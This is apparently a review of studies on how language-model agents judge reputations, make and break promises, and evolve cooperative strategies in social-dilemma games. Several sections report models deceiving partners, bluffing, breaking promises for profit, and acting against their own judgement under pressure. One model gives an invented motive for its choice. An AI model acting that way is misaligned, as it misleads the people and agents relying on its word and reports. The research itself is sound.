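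Stern judging fails because it never resolves a disagreement. Suppose Carol thinks Eve is good and Dan thinks she is bad. Carol will approve of Frank only if he helps Eve, and Dan only if he refuses, so they will disagree about Frank whatever he does. They will then disagree about people who deal with him.

Let x be the probability that two observers disagree about a player, and m the probability that exactly one of them makes a mistake when judging a donor. Observers who disagree about the recipient will also disagree about the donor, unless exactly one of them errs. Observers who agree about the recipient will disagree about the donor only if exactly one errs. After the next judgement, the probability of disagreement is

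x(1 − m) + (1 − x)m.

The disagreement rate x stops changing only at 1/2, however small m is, so two observers eventually agree no more often than they would by chance. If each observer errs 1 per cent of the time, m is about 0.02, and disagreement grows from zero to 25 per cent once observers have judged each player about 17 times. Uchida and Sasaki prove that each player eventually considers any other good with probability 1/2. A player who never helps is then as likely to be considered good as anyone else, so helping no longer brings any benefit.

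Image scoring avoids this problem because observers don't need to agree about the recipient. Simple standing avoids part of it, because Carol and Dan both approve if Frank helps Eve and disagree only if he refuses.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether that is enough. Pires and colleagues found that only rules close to image scoring sustained cooperation with private reputations. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) compared all 16 rules that depend on the act and the recipient's standing. They found that image scoring and stern judging are never stable, but simple standing can be, with nearly full cooperation when mistakes are rare. With a 10 per cent error rate, simple standing was stable when the benefit was 3 times the cost, but not when it was 1.1 or 20 times.

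Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested whether a few newcomers with another rule could spread in a very large population, whereas Pires and colleagues kept the rule fixed and followed a small population in which strategies also change by chance. A rule may keep out every rare invader and still become less common through a run of chance events. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki give a similar explanation for why simple standing failed in an earlier simulation by Christian Hilbe and colleagues.

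It is also unclear how private reputations would be if everyone consulted the same language model, since it would mostly give identical verdicts on identical descriptions. Disagreements would come from differences in wording, in what each person had seen, or in which model they asked. Pires and colleagues did not model a population that uses several models.

### Instructions, names and circumstances

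In a further test, the researchers added one of four instructions to the prompts for four of the models. The most consistent effect came from telling a model that its opinion could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. This moved all four towards image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of helping bad recipients rose from 62 to 87 per cent, and its approval of refusing them fell from 70 to 44 per cent. The goal seems to have led the models to praise help and condemn refusal. When reputations are public, however, image scoring sustains much less cooperation than stern judging.

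The models judged donors who refused bad recipients more harshly when asked whether the verdict would clearly reward cooperation and discourage non-cooperation. The other two instructions had less predictable effects. When told to consider what they would have done in the donor's place, Phi-4 approved of refusing bad recipients more often (84 per cent, up from 53), while Llama 3.1 8B approved less often of helping good ones. When asked to imagine everyone judging as it did, Llama 3.1 8B condemned nearly every donor, and its approval of helping good recipients fell from 85 to 2 per cent. None of the four instructions changed Qwen 2.5 7B's judgements much.

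Names also affected the verdicts. On average, the models were more lenient when a woman refused to help a man than when a man refused to help a woman. They also judged donors differently depending on the regions the two names suggested. Differences linked to gender or region reached almost 10 per cent.

The circumstances mattered more. When the prompt described a concrete need, such as money for food, and stated the costs and benefits, the models were almost 40 per cent less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient than when it mentioned only unspecified help. This may be reasonable, since refusing someone food is worse than refusing a vague favour. But it means a model's "rule" is an average over situations that the model treats quite differently.

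### Judging players in groups of three

A donor in the donation game faces one recipient, but a contribution to a public good may benefit players with both good and bad reputations. Wei, Wang and colleagues searched 262,144 combinations of assessment rule and strategy for a three-player public goods game with public reputations in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026). They found 128 that kept cooperation high and remained stable even when contributions grew by only 10 per cent before the group shared them.

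The researchers summarise these rules as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players must contribute when both of the others are in good standing. If exactly one is in bad standing, a player in good standing withholds its contribution and keeps its reputation. Verdicts about groups with two bad players can vary. Free riders are rare when they first appear, so two of them rarely land in the same group, and a rule that withheld help only in such groups would take effect too late.

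Wei and colleagues then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge each of the 12 possible situations 50 times. They labelled the actions X and Y to avoid loaded words. In a basic prompt, they described the game, the action and everyone's standing, and asked whether the action was acceptable. In a second prompt, they added the principles behind the leading eight as inspiration. In a third, they stated that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and that withholding help from someone in bad standing could be acceptable.

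Under the basic prompt, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every situation, much as in image scoring. The shift towards simple standing did not carry over to this game, even though both models are newer than any that Pires and colleagues tested. With the added information in the other two prompts, the models approved less often of helping bad players and more often of withholding, especially when both of the other players were bad. When only one was bad, they approved of withholding in a minority of cases. Using the words "cooperate" and "defect" produced a similar pattern.

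Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving to stop free riding early. But withholding help in a mixed group also hurts the player in good standing, so a model could reasonably disapprove of it. The researchers say that intuition might suggest withholding only when all the other players are bad, and they found their own rule through an exhaustive search. A model that knows only the two-player principles could easily extend them to groups in the intuitive way.

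### Judging and acting

Neither study made a model choose between giving something up to help another player and refusing. In Pires and colleagues' calculation, the language model only judges the simulated players, who choose whether to help, so the result does not depend on whether the model would follow its own rule. That would matter for AI agents that both judge one another and play the game.

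Some evidence suggests that models' choices follow their judgements. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models whether it was right to report a crime, whether people would report it and whether they themselves would. The offender ranged from a stranger to a family member. The models' own decisions were closer to what they considered right than to what they expected people to do. But these decisions were hypothetical too, and reporting a relative has no consequences for a language model.

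*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) put models under pressure to act against their judgement. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can protect several jobs by entering a false waiting time. OLMo-3-7B, an open model, judged that entering the true figure was right, but in the administrator's role it entered the false one in 20 of 32 attempts. It acted against its judgement in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening, and did so less often without the pressure.

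Llama 3.1 8B also showed such a gap, while Qwen 2.5 7B showed none that the test could detect. Pires and colleagues measured the assessment rules of both models. Another model built on the same base Llama network, but trained differently afterwards, also showed no gap, so the difference probably comes from the later training. When OLMo and Llama reasoned about the stakes before acting, their actions came closer to their own judgements.

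These scenarios concern honesty, rule-breaking and loyalty, not reputation games. Most of the models in Pires and colleagues' study approved of helping people in bad standing, but in the games that Tewolde and colleagues ran, models defected against 80 to 100 per cent of partners that had defected in the previous round. Both findings are consistent with simple standing, under which helping and refusing a bad recipient are equally acceptable. A direct test would need the same agents to judge and to act. Agents do both in the donation game of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, but the prompt also includes an instruction to be self-interested.

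## Promises and messages that bind no one

In some games, agents can send each other messages about their plans, such as "I will cooperate", but nothing forces them to follow through. Economists call these messages cheap talk because sending them, unlike signing a contract, doesn't change any payoffs.

### When a promise is worth believing

According to game theory, a player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma should ignore its partner's promise to cooperate. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so believing the promise would not change the player's best move. The promise is also poor evidence that the partner will cooperate. The partner gains from the player's cooperation even if it plans to defect, so honest and dishonest partners have the same reason to make the promise.

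Talk works far better when two friends are choosing where to meet for dinner. If one says "Luigi's" and the other believes it, the speaker does best by going there.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma lies between these cases. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the continuation probability is 0.8, and a player thinks its partner will either follow grim trigger or always defect. Following grim trigger earns the player 10 points on average against the first kind of partner and 4 against the second. Always defecting earns 7 and 5. If p is the probability that the partner follows grim trigger, cooperating is better when

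10p + 4(1 − p) > 7p + 5(1 − p),

which means p > 1/4. A message that raises this probability from 20 to 30 per cent therefore changes the best move without changing any payoff. Once the partner believes the speaker and plans to reciprocate, the speaker also has a reason to keep its word, since 10 is more than 7.

However, a constant defector also benefits if its partner believes the same promise, because it then earns 7 instead of 5. The listener therefore has to judge how often liars send that message. A "babbling" equilibrium also always exists, in which listeners ignore every message and senders have no reason to make their messages informative. Talk can therefore help in a repeated game, but theory does not predict that it will. Repetition lets a listener check each promise against the sender's next move.

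### Noise and forgiveness

Talk could be especially useful when players make mistakes, because a defection alone doesn't show whether it was deliberate. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma 3, a small Google model with 12 billion parameters, play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the agents knew only that there was a 70 per cent chance of another round after each one. Each action had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed by the program. The prompt included a warning that players sometimes took unintended actions.

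Reciprocal strategies perform badly with this much noise. The chance that at least one of the two actions is reversed in any round is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. Two grim-trigger players would therefore cooperate for only about five rounds on average, and two tit-for-tat players would return to mutual cooperation only when another mistake cancelled the first.

The researchers gave each agent one of three personas. Neutral agents received no special instructions. Benevolent agents cared about their partner's payoff as much as their own and did not wish to deceive, but would defend their score against exploitation. Deceptive agents cared more about their own payoff, and their prompt suggested that they might consider misleading the other player. After choosing a move, each agent wrote one sentence, which its partner read before the next round. Agents in the control games exchanged no messages.

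In one game without messages, two neutral agents cooperated until round 6, when one defected to "probe the opponent's strategy". Each then copied the other's last move, so one returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. In a game with messages, two neutral agents both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it was defecting this round but hoped they could both cooperate from then on. Both cooperated in round 18 and in most later rounds.

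These two games are only illustrations, and the one without messages broke down after a deliberate defection, not an accident. But the averages show the same pattern. After mutual defection, neutral agents returned to cooperation 9 per cent of the time without messages and 22 per cent with them.

That is still a modest recovery rate. With messages, two neutral agents averaged 2.33 points a round. Because of the noise, a pair that always tried to cooperate would average 2.89, and one that always tried to defect would average 1.29. Two programs playing plain tit-for-tat without messages would have averaged about 2.37 over 30 such rounds.

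The benevolent agents chose to cooperate surprisingly rarely, in 28 per cent of rounds without messages and 33 per cent with them. The instruction to defend their score may have led them to treat accidents as exploitation.

Deceptive agents broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1 per cent for neutral agents and none for benevolent ones. In this game, deceptive agents averaged only 1.69 points against neutral partners, who could stop cooperating with them, while neutral agents averaged 2.33 and benevolent agents 2.34 against the same type of partner. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues simulated selection with replicator dynamics, the deceptive type died out in the games with messages, and the benevolent type usually took over. Because benevolent and neutral agents scored almost the same, the evidence that deceivers lose is stronger than the evidence about which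 type replaces them.

### A lone deceiver in a group

The same model then played a public goods game in groups of four. In each round, each agent either harvested apples or cleaned up waste. The harvesters divided the apples equally and the cleaners got none. Waste grew by 8 units a round and each cleaner removed 4, so two cleaners could keep it level. If too few agents cleaned, the apple supply eventually shrank. Messages went to the whole group.

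The researchers placed one agent among three of another type and recorded the average payoff per round:

| Group | Lone agent, silent | Lone agent, with messages | Each of the others, silent | Each of the others, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive among three benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Deceptive among three neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| Neutral among three benevolent | 4.03 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 2.39 |
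| Benevolent among three neutral | 2.03 | 2.17 | 2.45 | 2.07 |

Messages nearly doubled the payoff of a deceptive agent among benevolent ones. The group's total rose by only 1.09 points, so most of the deceiver's extra 3.37 points came from the others. Deceptive agents promised to clean in 43 per cent of the rounds in which they harvested. The other agents cleaned in 71 to 78 per cent of rounds with messages, compared with 62 or 63 per cent without. A neutral agent among benevolent ones, however, earned much less with messages than without.

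Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the contrast with the two-player game to the common good, since an agent that stops cleaning hurts everyone, not just the deceiver. They also suggest that no particular agent had a reason to expose a liar. But every agent saw a record of who had harvested and who had cleaned, so each had evidence of the deception. The agents may have kept cleaning because of a weakness in this one small model. Because the prompt suggested the deception, these results do not show how often agents would lie unprompted.

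### Promises that the models did not choose

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on public promises in six single-round games. In each prompt, the researchers told the model what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, then asked for its actual move. They had assigned these announcements so that every model would face the same situations. They also told the model to maximise its final payout.

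The models broke 56.6 per cent of their promises on average, from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of this would be expected from a player that ignored its announcement. Three of the games had two options and three had six, so such a player would break its promise half the time in the first group and five-sixths of the time in the second, an average of 66.7 per cent. GPT-5-mini had exactly this rate. This looks more like indifference to an assigned announcement than eagerness to deceive, and theory gives a selfish player no reason to behave differently in a single round.

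Shi and colleagues also classified broken promises by who would gain if the others kept theirs:

| Effect of breaking the promise | Share of opportunities taken, % |
|---|---|
| The model gains and the group is no worse off | 72.9 |
| The model gains and the group loses | 38.4 |
| The model does not gain but the group does | 27.7 |
| Neither the model nor the group gains | 19.3 |

Some broken promises helped everyone. In one fishing game, the lake collapses and all three players get nothing if they catch more than nine fish in total. Suppose two players announce and catch four fish each, and the model has announced two. If the model keeps its promise, the lake collapses. If it catches only one fish, the lake survives, but this counts as a broken promise.

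In the public goods game, by contrast, breaking a promise for profit always meant contributing less to the group. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini broke 83 per cent of their promises, the same rate that always contributing nothing, whatever they had announced, would produce. Qwen3-30B kept all of its promises in this game.

The models seem to have trusted other players' announcements more than they kept to their own. In the "weakest link" game, each player's reward rises with the lowest effort in the group and falls with their own effort, so a player does best by matching the lowest effort among the others. GPT-5's choices were consistent with always matching the lowest effort the others had announced, even though those announcements were no more binding than the promises GPT-5 broke.

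To measure awareness, the researchers had GPT-5.1 rate the models' explanations of 20,428 broken promises. They conclude that most models broke promises without showing awareness of it. But by the researchers' own figures, 49.6 per cent of the explanations never mention the announcement, and the share is above half for only three of the nine models. It was 83 per cent for GPT-5-mini, 26 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19 per cent for Qwen3-235B. The prompt asked for brief reasoning, so leaving out the announcement is weak evidence that a model had overlooked it.

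An explanation that mentions the announcement can still be inaccurate. In one case Claude wrote, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more", although the researchers had chosen the announcement. The judge gave this invented motive the highest score for awareness.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues looked for signs of deception inside Gemma. The deceptive agents' private reasoning did not reveal which promises they would break, but a classifier trained on the network's internal activity separated broken promises from sincere ones perfectly. The researchers take this as a sign that the network represents deceptive intent. However, they recorded the activity just as the model was stating its move, so the classifier may have detected only the choice between cooperating and defecting. Also, only 25 of the 1,261 promises in the classifier's data were sincere.

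### Threats, bluffs and changes of plan

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), agents chose their own announcements. Twenty copies of GPT-5-mini built up industry and armies for up to 40 turns while drawing on a shared biosphere. If the biosphere ran out, everyone lost. The researchers misled the agents into thinking that green industry could restore it. Agents could attack their neighbours, and in most runs they first announced whom, if anyone, they would attack next turn.

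Without permission to lie, 44 per cent of declarations did not match what the agent did next, compared with 65 per cent when the prompt allowed lying. Most of the mismatches were bluffs, in which an agent threatened an attack and did not carry it out, or diversions, in which it attacked a different neighbour. Diversions rose from 17 to 34 per cent of declarations when lying was allowed. Promising peace and then attacking made up only 0.4 to 2 per cent.

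Calling all of these lies is too strong. The agents declared their plans a turn ahead, and their neighbours' armies had changed by the time they acted, so an honest agent could have decided that the declared target was no longer worth attacking. Broken promises of peace are a clearer sign of deceit, but the low figure is their share of all declarations. If agents rarely promised peace, they may have broken a higher share of those promises.

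The declarations still had large effects. When agents could make them, the share of runs that ended with the biosphere exhausted fell from 40 to 7 per cent, so the group was more likely to last to the end. But attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 a run, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65 to 35 per cent. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that the declarations reorganised the fighting instead of reducing it.

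Showing the agents a record of how truthful their neighbours had been barely changed how often they lied. It did reduce attacks after a promise of peace, which were already rare. None of the runs with this record ended in collapse, compared with 13 per cent of runs with declarations but no record.

### The content of a message and its mere presence

A language model's next move may depend on any text in its prompt, so a change in behaviour after a message does not prove that the model responded to the message's meaning. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested this with four open models of seven to nine billion parameters. The models played ten rounds of four games, from the prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game. In half the matches, each player sent one sentence before each round.

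Agents' moves differed from their previous ones 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. Strangely, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its move every round in more than nine-tenths of its games without messages, even in the harmony game, where it had no reason to defect. Steadier play need not be more cooperative, but messages also raised the cooperation rate by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game.

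Lorè and colleagues then replayed recorded games and replaced only the latest message. They compared the partner's real message with unrelated text, either on its own or presented as the partner's message. The table gives the reduction in switching, in percentage points, compared with no message, so a negative number means that the model became less steady:

| Model | Messages throughout the game | Replay: partner's real message | Replay: unrelated text | Replay: unrelated text presented as the partner's |
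|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.2 | 12.9 | 7.4 | −8.2 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 73.5 | −0.8 | 2.4 | −10.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −6.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 8.3 | 4.4 | 4.8 | −0.5 |

The content of messages clearly made a difference with Qwen, where a real message worked much better than unrelated text in the same format. But the unrelated text still produced more than half of the real message's effect. With Falcon, unrelated text worked as well as the real message. Granite's results are the most puzzling, because messages made its games far steadier while the latest message had almost no effect. The benefit may have built up over earlier rounds, or it may have come from writing messages rather than reading them.

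None of the other experiments with messages described here used unrelated text as a control, so part of the improvement that Tirapongprasert and colleagues found in honest agents could have come from having a message in the prompt, whatever it said. The deceptive agents' success in the public goods game is harder to explain that way.

### People talking to GPT-5.2 and to each other

Talk has done much more to increase cooperation among people. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment that Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler published in 2024, one action in ten came out wrong, as in the Gemma games. Anwar and Georgalos calculated from the experiment's data that people cooperated 26 per cent of the time without talking, 79 per cent after one chat before the first round, and 90 per cent when they could chat before every round.

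Anwar and Georgalos used the same payoffs and continuation probability but removed the noise, and most of their 234 participants played and talked with GPT-5.2:

| Partner and communication | Participants' cooperation, % |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49 |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before the first round | 84 |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85 |
| Another person, chat before every round | 76 |

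This is close to a direct demonstration of how cheap talk can work. GPT-5.2's opening behaviour hardly changed, as it cooperated at the start of about nine games in ten or more with or without chat. But chat changed what people did in the first round, before they had seen any of the model's moves. By the earlier calculation, a player in this game should cooperate if it puts the chance of a reciprocating partner above 27 per cent, and one conversation apparently persuaded most people that the chance was that high. Without chat, people had to learn this from experience, and the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 34 per cent in the first three games to 52 per cent in the last three.

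Chatting before every round added almost nothing with GPT-5.2, but it added 11 points among Dvorak and Fehrler's participants. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, which left little for chat to repair. The noise in the earlier experiment may also explain the difference, since accidental defections give players something to talk about even when both mean well.

According to the paper's abstract, participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. These figures combine messages from people and GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 made nearly all the threats. When the players could chat before every round, it made a threat in 64 per cent of its turns, compared with 1.6 per cent for people, so the unfulfilled threats were mostly the model's. They may have been bluffs, or GPT-5.2 may have accepted an apology, since the players talked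 between a defection and the next move. Without chat, it punished almost every defection, for 2.4 rounds on average.

No experiment described here found that talk affects cooperation between language models as strongly as it does between people. In Dvorak and Fehrler's games, a single chat raised people's cooperation by 53 percentage points. With the same error rate, messages raised cooperation among benevolent Gemma agents by 5 points. However, the models that talked to each other were all small or mid-sized, and the Gemma agents exchanged one sentence at a time, without a real conversation. Larger models might also gain less from talking, because several already cooperate with one another in repeated games without it.

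People don't seem to need elaborate messages to cooperate. When Anwar and Georgalos let pairs of people chat before every round, the median message was two words long, and nobody threatened to punish a defection. One explanation from social psychology is that discussion leads people to make commitments, which they feel bound to honour. However, in a 2013 experiment, Gabriele Camera and colleagues found that structured promises did not increase cooperation among strangers.

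## Strategies inherited, copied and voted on

Agents can also pass on a whole strategy in words. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had successful agents in a donation game leave written advice for newcomers, to test whether cooperation would grow over ten generations.

### Advice from the survivors

Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. In each round, a donor gave away any share of its units and the recipient received twice that amount. Agents swapped roles every round and never met the same partner twice, so no agent could repay a gift directly. A donor saw what share its recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient of that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps.

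The six richest agents survived and six new ones joined. Each newcomer read the survivors' strategies and scores, with instructions to modify this advice into its own strategy. Every agent was also instructed to maximise its own units. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models.

Gifts compound in this game because recipients can pass on what they receive. The average agent would finish with 30,720 units if everyone always gave everything, but only about 394 if everyone always gave half. Small differences in generosity therefore produce much larger differences in average final wealth, the study's main measure.

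Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's groups grew reliably richer over the generations. In each model's best run, the average share donated rose 4.35 per cent a generation for Claude and 1.23 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o. Several Gemini groups improved for a while and then collapsed. All five GPT-4o groups declined, although GPT-4o had nearly always contributed to the common pot in Li and Shirado's study.

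Two of the five Claude groups also failed. Their first generations gave 44 and 47 per cent on average, compared with 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three successful groups. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group needs a minimum level of initial generosity. The results fit this explanation, but with only five groups, the two that failed would have the two lowest starting averages one time in ten by chance.

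In another version, donors could punish recipients by spending units to take away twice as many from them. Gemini's agents punished in 14.3 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer than without the option. GPT-4o's results hardly changed. Claude's groups ended up richer, but they punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. So few punishments can't have had much direct effect. The improvement may have come from the threat of punishment, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them, or from chance differences between runs.

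### How a written strategy changed

One first-generation Claude agent planned to give 40 per cent in the first round and then the average of the donations it could see, kept between 10 and 70 per cent. A tenth-generation agent opened with 62 per cent. After that, it took a weighted average of the donations it could see, with most of the weight on the recipient's own, and added 19 percentage points, up to a limit of 89 per cent. It gave much less to recipients who had given less than 24 per cent. Its strategy also included a bonus for the final rounds, which never took effect because agents didn't know when the game would end.

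These changes made free riding unprofitable. A group that followed the first strategy would stay at 40 per cent, while a group that followed the second would reach the 89 per cent limit by the third round. By a rough calculation, an agent that never gave anything would finish about 30 per cent richer than the others in the first group and about 40 per cent poorer in the second.

It was still a crude way to judge other agents. Suppose Ann gave Bob little because Bob had given nothing. Under simple standing, Bob's record would excuse her, but under this strategy it counts against her, because his zero lowers the average. The other two late Claude strategies that Vallinder and Hughes print have the same flaw. Claude's groups became less cooperative when donors could see only one step back, but donors may simply have used the extra steps to gauge how generous the group was.

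GPT-4o's strategies also became more complicated, but less generous. One from the first generation opened by giving 20 per cent, while one from the tenth opened by giving 6 per cent.

Selection doesn't fully explain these paths. In six generations of Claude's best run, the survivors had been more generous than the agents that were eliminated. This happened in two generations of GPT-4o's best run. But Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that each model may add its own bias when it rewrites advice. A control in which a random half survived would show how much selection contributes.

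### Selection among prompted attitudes

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. GPT-4o then turned every strategy into a program. Each prompt specified an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude. In some versions, the model also criticised and rewrote its strategy, or first planned for an everyday situation such as a trade negotiation.

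Twelve players then competed in matches of 1,000 rounds. After each tournament, the simulation replaced a random player with a copy of another, picking high earners to copy more often, until all the players had the same attitude. This process is similar to replicator dynamics but for small populations. An attitude with no advantage would take over with a probability equal to its initial share of the population, which is one third if all three attitudes started with equal shares.

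*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. The table gives the percentage of populations that aggressive strategies took over, first with the direct prompt and then after self-criticism. "Noise" means each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed.

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
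|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No advantage* | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 14 → 19 | 16 → 28 | 66 → 49 | 59 → 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 → 16 | 15 → 37 | 36 → 50 | 41 → 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 23 | 24 → 29 | 12 → 59 | 60 → 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 → 21 | 20 → 36 | 24 → 56 | 61 → 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 → 27 | 31 → 32 | 36 → 62 | 63 → 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 → 4 | 14 → 25 | 22 → 28 | 52 → 60 |

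The main finding held in both studies. From an equal start without noise, aggressive strategies with every model and prompt took over less often than chance would predict. Noise, which makes an attack harder to tell from an accident, helped them in every case from the same start, again in both studies.

Self-criticism also helped aggressive strategies in both studies, largely by making them less aggressive, though both papers treat this success as a danger. Before self-criticism, two aggressive strategies by Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 1.00 point a round against each other, the payoff for constant mutual defection. Afterwards they earned 2.43, not far below the 3 points for full cooperation.

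Zúñiga Bolívar measures cooperative bias differently, by counting the cases in which the cooperative attitude won most often, and finds it in 10 of 12. This count means little, because the neutral strategies cooperated almost as much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not among the 10 only because the neutral attitude won four more of its 500 runs than the cooperative one.

Two other conclusions are less secure. Noise reduced cooperative takeovers by about 6 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the developer is the strongest predictor of the outcome, although Google's two models differed significantly from each other. Each developer's model wrote the code for its own strategies, whereas GPT-4o had written all the code in the original study, so some differences could come from programming.

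Selection could not produce a new norm in these experiments because it only acted on three attitudes specified in the prompt. More tellingly, models asked to be neutral mostly wrote something like tit-for-tat. They had apparently learned this cooperative strategy in training, before any selection took place.

### Copying in large groups

Tit-for-tat is hard to use in a large group, where a player can't single out a defector. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. The study simulated 512 users, who each chose one of three models and told it to be either selfish or collective-minded. Users then tended to copy those who earned more.

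| Game | Collective-minded users, groups of 4, % | Welfare, groups of 4, % | Collective-minded users, groups of 64, % | Welfare, groups of 64, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40 | 65 | 11 | 4 |
| Preventing a disaster | 18 | 57 | 9 | 23 |
| Shared resource | 56 | 91 | 19 | 15 |

(Welfare runs from 0 for the worst possible total payoff to 100 for the best.)

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective-minded agents by chance, and that others then copy these agents because of their high earnings. But group size also changed the incentives. The public goods game always doubled contributions, so a contributor got back half of each point in a group of four but only 3 per cent in a group of 64. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of more players and lower returns on the collapse.

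Imitation clearly produced the decline here, because the simulated users copied others by a formula. No language model decided whom to copy.

### Fishing villages that talk

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), language models had to work out a rule by talking. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double before the next month, up to 100 tons.

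If the lake holds h tons and the agents catch x in total, the next month starts with 2(h − x) tons, so the stock doesn't shrink if x is at most h/2. With a full lake, each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends permanently.

Most models exhausted the resource, often in the first month. GPT-4o did best, lasting all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs across the lake and two similar scenarios, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47 per cent. Agents overused the resource 21 per cent less when they could communicate than when they could not.

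The agents also did much better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted alike, which Piatti and colleagues call universalization. According to the instruction quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. That amount is the sustainable limit, so some of the improvement may have come from giving the agents the result of the calculation, rather than from the moral perspective.

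Piatti and colleagues also tested whether a group's rule would hold when a selfish newcomer joined. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months, then were joined by a fifth that knew nothing of what they had agreed. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In one run the newcomer took a large catch, and the others persuaded it to take less in later months. This is better evidence of a norm than steady fishing by identical agents, because the group had to defend the rule against an agent that didn't share it.

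### Proposing rules and voting

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) replaced the discussion with a vote and gave agents less information. The agents played villagers who chose a fishing effort between 0 and 1 without knowing how quickly the fish regrew or how effort affected the catch. They saw other villagers' efforts and earnings, could punish another villager, and revised a personal strategy. Each then proposed a rule for the village, and the winning proposal went into everyone's next prompt.

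The prompt also gave each villager an opening belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Take as much as you can before others do". A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the fish ran out or a villager starved.

When fish regrew quickly, DeepSeek-R1's villages often lasted all 50 rounds, especially when the agents started with selfish beliefs. Villages of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted until about round 30, whatever their initial beliefs. When fish regrew slowly, villages of larger models lasted longer with altruistic beliefs, while villages of smaller models collapsed early with either kind.

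Gupta and colleagues think Claude and GPT-4o were too cautious, since their catches settled at a low level. If so, their villages may have ended because a villager starved while the lake still had fish. But the sample rules in the paper don't make GPT-4o look cautious. Both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 started with a rule of full effort. By round 10, DeepSeek-R1's village had cut the target to 0.6, while GPT-4o's allowed 0.9. GPT-4o's village didn't reach 0.6 until round 30. DeepSeek-R1's later rules also required villagers to contribute to a common pool, although the simulation gave them no way to do so.

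To find out what kept villages going, the researchers removed the vote, the information about others' success, or both:

| What villagers had | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Information about others' success only | 17.6 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

(The last figure follows from the other three and the published overall average.) The vote made most of the difference. Information about others' success added little on its own and may have done harm when combined with the vote, perhaps because the villagers doing best in the short run were overfishing. Villages with selfish opening beliefs and only a vote lasted 38 rounds on average. However, GPT-4o's villages lasted only 17 rounds with the vote alone, compared with 32 for the other two models tested, so a shared rule didn't help every model.

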